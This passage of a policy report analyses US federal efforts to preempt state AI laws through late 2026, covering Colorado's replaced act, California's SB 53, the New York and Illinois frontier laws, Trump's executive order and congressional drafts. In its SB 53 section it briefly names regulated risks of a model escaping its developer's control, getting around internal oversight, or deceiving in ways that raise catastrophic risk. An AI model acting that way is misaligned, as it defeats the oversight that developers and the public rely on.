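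The point about remedies goes too far. A state can prohibit a result, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm, without specifying how to train the model. Companies can also filter a model's inputs and outputs, so they don't always have to retrain it to comply. The point about evidence is harder to answer. If states cannot require developers to keep and share records, they may have the power to ban discriminatory hiring software but no practical way to identify it.

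Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reaches a more moderate conclusion. It expects a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public to survive the draft fairly easily, but finds laws that require changes to training or testing before release harder to classify. Colorado's original act is also hard to classify. Fu and Phillips-Robins counted it as the one broad law on development, but its duties depended on someone using the system for decisions about people.

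The distinction between development and deployment therefore works better as a guide for Congress than as wording in a statute. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by listing the duties it wants to take over, such as safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models. Bullock recommends something similar, giving the example of a federal law on whistleblowers and frontier transparency that would displace only state laws on those subjects.

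### The same test in December 2026

State law has changed a good deal since Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote. The judgments below are this report's own, and apply their criteria to the law as of early December 2026.

Colorado is no longer much of an outlier. Its AI Act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement, which had passed the senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. Developers must still tell their customers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. People who receive an adverse decision can request corrections to their data and human review of the result.

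The replacement's duties begin on 1 January 2027, though enforcement may come later. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April, and the court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce that act or any replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the pause was still in force in October.

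Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, now calls it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026), which supports the view that the original rule was flawed. But the state corrected the flaw itself, under pressure from industry, and no other state had copied the act. Congress lost nothing by waiting, and Fu and Phillips-Robins had been right to say that the law might not succeed even in Colorado.

State rules on automated decisions still differ. California's regulations also start on 1 January, with "vastly different thresholds" from Colorado's, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. A business in both states has to work out two sets of duties. But these rules concern hiring, lending and similar uses, where the Carnegie commentary considers local choice worth some inconvenience.

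Their test now gives a different result for frontier models. California had not yet enacted SB 53 when they wrote. It has since done so, and New York followed with its own law in December 2025 and Illinois on 6 July 2026. All three laws use the same computing threshold and require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. New York's lawmakers had considered banning releases that posed "unreasonable" risks, but their law, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's.

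*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork", noting that only Illinois requires annual independent audits, and that Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident while California gives them 15 days. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) finds the laws similar enough for one compliance program to cover all three. Crowell & Moring's view is more relevant to the test, because a developer that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor can satisfy every state, so the laws do not yet conflict.

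The timing nevertheless suits federal action, because the state rules are not yet entrenched. Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and audits do not begin until 2028. There are also signs of the coalition that the authors found behind earlier statutes. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that the Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, said when he signed the law that Congress should pass something similar. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued for a national framework on behalf of OpenAI and warned that states might otherwise drift into a patchwork. But AI developers have less motive to compromise than carmakers, who turned to Congress because they feared a third standard. The states have kept their AI laws so similar that developers so far face something close to a single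 standard.

The frontier laws meet only one of the conditions for acting against an outlier. They have become a national standard in practice, since they cover any major developer whose models people in those states can use. But three large states with similar laws are not an outlier, and there is no consensus that the laws are flawed. Only Illinois requires audits, and that requirement could well affect how developers work everywhere. Yet Lehane lists independent audits among the essential elements of a national standard, a kind of industry support that Vermont's labels never had. The House draft would require audits every six months.

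Federal expertise is a good reason for Congress to put a federal body in charge of testing for dangerous capabilities, and some of that testing requires classified information. It is a weaker reason to override the state laws, which mostly require disclosure. Illinois put an emergency management agency in charge of its law. The agency probably employs few AI researchers, but it can rely on private auditors for the technical work. CAISI would also need more independence and a firmer legal basis before it could take over.

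The case for a federal standard on frontier models is therefore stronger than it was in 2025, but the case for overriding state laws before such a standard exists is not. A strong standard might not need to override them, because all three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of at least some of their own requirements. Illinois will do so only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If Congress passed a standard without audits, developers would still have to comply with Illinois's law unless the federal statute expressly preempted it.

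## The attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025 Republicans have tried to override state AI laws, first through Congress and then by executive order. A few months before the first attempt, *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) argued that states had become "regulators of first resort" for new technologies because Congress was slow to legislate. Kohler, a nonresident scholar at Carnegie California, thought AI was the most widespread example and potentially the most consequential. The number of state AI laws in 2024 supports him on how widespread it was, but most of those laws were narrow and did not necessarily require much.

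### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included the moratorium, which would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems for ten years. The two main exceptions were general laws that did not single out AI, such as ordinary rules against fraud, and laws that encouraged the spread of AI. The bill would not have replaced the blocked state laws with federal rules.

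Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending and tax measures by a simple majority. A plain ban on state laws fits poorly into a budget bill, so senators rewrote the moratorium so that only states that wanted certain federal money would have to pause their AI regulation.

The change did not satisfy conservative opponents, who included Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus. Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* calls ten years "a lifetime in AI development" and objects that the ban would have blocked safeguards on mental health chatbots. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* says such a ban might have prevented laws like Tennessee's, which prohibits unauthorized AI cloning of musicians' voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise and then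 abandoned it. She said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

Blackburn was therefore objecting to preempting state laws before Congress had passed federal laws to replace them, and she wanted those federal laws to be preemptive. Opposition to the moratorium was also weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

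Two days after the vote, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (Kohler, 2025) compared the dispute to the one over digital privacy. States had passed privacy laws because Congress had not. Republicans in particular had called for a federal law to override them, but disagreement over preemption helped sink the federal bills. Kohler expected the same tension to persist in AI policy. He advised Congress to seriously address public safety and security first, which would give it a more credible claim to take over from the states.

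Kohler also thought the moratorium's supporters had overlooked how restrained the states had been. He attributed that restraint mainly to the states' wish to attract investment. CSIS found that the strictest proposals for frontier models had failed while more moderate ones became law. That confirms the restraint but not Kohler's explanation for it, since a bill can also fail because companies lobby well or legislators doubt that it would work.

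He thought the defeat might deter Congress from trying again soon, but Republican leaders tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and gave up only in early December. He was more accurate about the president. He wrote that an administration "keen on executive power" might try to displace state laws through agency rules, or have the Justice Department argue that states were intruding on national security. Five months later Trump ordered both agency action and lawsuits.

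### What SB 53 requires

By then California had given the administration a more important target, SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins set out the law's main duties shortly after Newsom signed it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must occur in one of a few ways, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

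Each company chooses its own methods and standards, but the law then requires it to follow them. The framework must also cover risks from models that only employees use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's internal oversight. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

This approach lets safety practices change faster than legislators could rewrite them, but it also lets a company promise very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

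Singer and Phillips-Robins had a related worry that the high bar for incident reports, while sparing companies work, might leave governments too poorly informed to prevent later harm. Developers need to report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. A year later, in *Trust but Verify*, they and their coauthors still wanted California to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of those coauthors, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

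### How the December 2025 order works

Trump's order uses five tools against state AI laws, but none can override a state law without the backing of a court, an existing statute or Congress.

| Instrument | Purpose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Sue states over their AI laws | A court must find the law unconstitutional or in conflict with existing federal law |
| Commerce Department list | Identify the state laws that deserve a challenge | The list has no legal force of its own |
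| Grant conditions | Withhold discretionary grants, especially broadband money, from states that overregulate AI | Congress must have left the agency that discretion |
| Communications and trade commissions | Issue rules and guidance on AI disclosures and truthfulness that supersede state ones | Each commission needs power over the subject from a statute |
| White House legislative proposal | Ask Congress to preempt state laws | Congress must pass it |

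Trump argued in the order that fifty different sets of rules would make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He also argued that laws like Colorado's could push developers to make their models' answers less truthful to avoid unequal results for different groups. David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, added that a patchwork of rules could make the United States lose its lead over China.

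*Congress should lead on AI policy not the states*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports the point about borders with *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. Iowa had regulated each truck in isolation, but the trucks belonged to a national network, so the ban disrupted traffic across the country. A state law restricting how developers train a model could have a similar effect.

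In *Kassel*, the Court struck down Iowa's law without a new federal statute, but it has since made such challenges harder to win, which makes the case less useful to the order's task force. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California's position would have been much weaker if Congress had expressly preempted such rules. This helps explain why most legal commentators, according to Bateman, expected the administration to have difficulty winning in court.

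### Four judgments of the order

Bateman and his colleagues each assessed the order four days after it was signed. Bateman thought the practical need for preemption was "questionable at best", because the state laws contained few glaring examples of overreach. He also saw confusion about what preemption was for. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked Congress for relief from 781 proposed state bills. But days before the order, the company proposed its own California ballot measure on companion chatbots, which the Justice Department could in principle sue to block.

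Bateman's reading of existing laws does not fully address the White House's concern, which was mostly about the laws states would pass next. States did pass more, including the frontier laws in New York and Illinois. In September 2026, California created a framework for independent bodies to assess AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). By November it was planning mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The White House was right to expect more regulation, but the three frontier laws were so similar that they did not produce the conflict Sacks had feared.

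Phillips-Robins saw the order as political signaling with little legal force, since the executive branch has few ways to control domestic AI regulation without Congress. He expected it to discourage some Republican legislators and many Democratic states to position themselves against it. California, New York and Illinois, which all have Democratic governments, fit the second prediction but are not evidence about the first. He also expected the court cases to take years. The best-known case over a state AI law, xAI's suit against Colorado, was still unresolved in October 2026.

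Leicht judged the order by whether it would lead to durable legislation. He wrote that it might push Congress to act, or it might harden opponents, who could be happy to wait until after the midterms. He thought the second outcome slightly more likely because there was no obvious bill to attach preemption to. His forecast was good, because although a serious bipartisan bill did appear in June 2026, the Democrat behind it, Representative Lori Trahan, said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support it.

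Singer made the most specific prediction, that the most likely result would be a federal system for reporting AI incidents. He thought the rest of the order had little force. He based this prediction on a clause in SB 53 that lets California defer to an equivalent federal reporting standard. That standard can be a law, a regulation or even a guidance document, so an agency could issue one without Congress.

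Singer described this clause as one that "invites preemption", but unlike ordinary preemption, it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services decide whether the federal standard is good enough. The clause also covers only incident reports, so the duties to publish a framework and protect whistleblowers would remain. Singer's forecast had not come true by the midterms, when mandatory federal incident reporting was still a proposal in Congress. He was right on two broader points. States remained at the center of AI policy in 2026, and New York and Illinois converged on California's approach, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

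Singer and Leicht disagreed about why the technology companies stayed silent. Leicht suspected a growing gap between what was popular in the Washington debate over preemption and what developers needed, whereas Singer pointed to the companies' dislike of legal uncertainty. Kohler's July article supports Singer's explanation. Meta, Google and OpenAI had all used their money and prestige to support the moratorium, so they cared about preemption. But the order was likely to lead mostly to lawsuits instead of the legal certainty a statute would have given them.

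### The Great American AI Act

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, but the most detailed attempt at a compromise came from the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. The draft would create a federal system of regulation in exchange for a three-year ban on state rules for model development.

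Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. It would give CAISI a basis in statute, $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as they do under SB 53, and the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what they publish, which would address the problem of xAI's thin framework. It could also make audits more reliable than they are likely to be in Illinois, where companies will choose and pay their own auditors and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock fears that auditors there would compete to be the least demanding.

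He also endorsed Leicht's argument that the federal government urgently needs to build its capacity to regulate AI. If the technology threatens national security, only the federal government will have the resources and authority to respond, and it cannot assemble the necessary expertise in a few months. On this argument, a federal system is worth having even if it at first duplicates state requirements. Its value would depend on the Commerce Department, though, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety.

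Even so, Bullock judged the draft "net-negative" as written because its preemption would reach too far. Trahan's office presented the preemption as fairly limited. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), her office said the bill would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It would also "federalize" the three frontier laws, leaving state attorneys general to enforce the new federal standards.

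Bullock doubted courts would read the ban so narrowly. He expected them to look at what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban was in effect such a rule. A state law on chatbots could fail in the same way if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement law and parts of a Texas law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that it would put many laws on child safety and chatbots in doubt.

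Bullock was even more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI systems became more capable and their risks harder to deny. The White House had also been thinking mainly about future state laws, but it expected them to be harmful, whereas Bullock expected some to be necessary. The three-year limit reduces the danger of locking in weak rules, but Congress could extend the ban, and three years is a long time in AI development.

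Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replaced only the state laws on those subjects. The draft's whistleblower section shows how hard it would be to write such an even exchange. The section protects employees who report violations of federal law, while SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix this section.

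### The Senate talks and the midterms

The Senate draft of September 2026 could have gone further. It would have paired preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models. Majority Leader John Thune and Cruz were negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan noted that companies could challenge a blocked release in court and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

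Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered this bill the most likely route to federal action that year. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Democrats then proposed their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers and the top Senate Commerce Committee Democrat's framework on catastrophic risks.

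Two days after Democrats won both chambers, Arthur Nelson, a co-director of Carnegie's technology program, wrote that federal AI policy had been in a "holding pattern" because Democrats had preferred to campaign on AI rather than compromise (*What the New Democratic Congress Can (and Can’t) Do on Foreign Policy*, Acton, Baer and colleagues, 2026). This supports Leicht's forecast that opponents of preemption would wait. Bateman had warned that being the "pro-AI" party could hurt Republicans in the midterms, but the result is weak evidence that it did, since a president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

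Nelson expected the weakened White House to be less able to deter states from passing new laws, which would pressure the industry's allies to accept a stronger national standard. That pressure will depend on what the states do, since three similar laws have given developers little reason to concede much. Mandatory standards in California, or a state law that clearly differed from the others, would give developers more reason to concede.

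The president's veto gives the industry some bargaining power too. Londono thought that a Democratic Congress and a president who favors few rules created an opportunity for a light federal law that dealt with the main concerns. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) also wanted Congress rather than the states to act, but called for decisive control of a technology they consider central to national security.

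Nelson was mainly unsure whether Democrats would seek a limited deal on technical risks or a broader fight over AI's effects on society. A limited deal would be close to the exchange Bullock recommends. A broader bill would also have to address subjects such as child safety, where supporters of state laws would not easily give them up.
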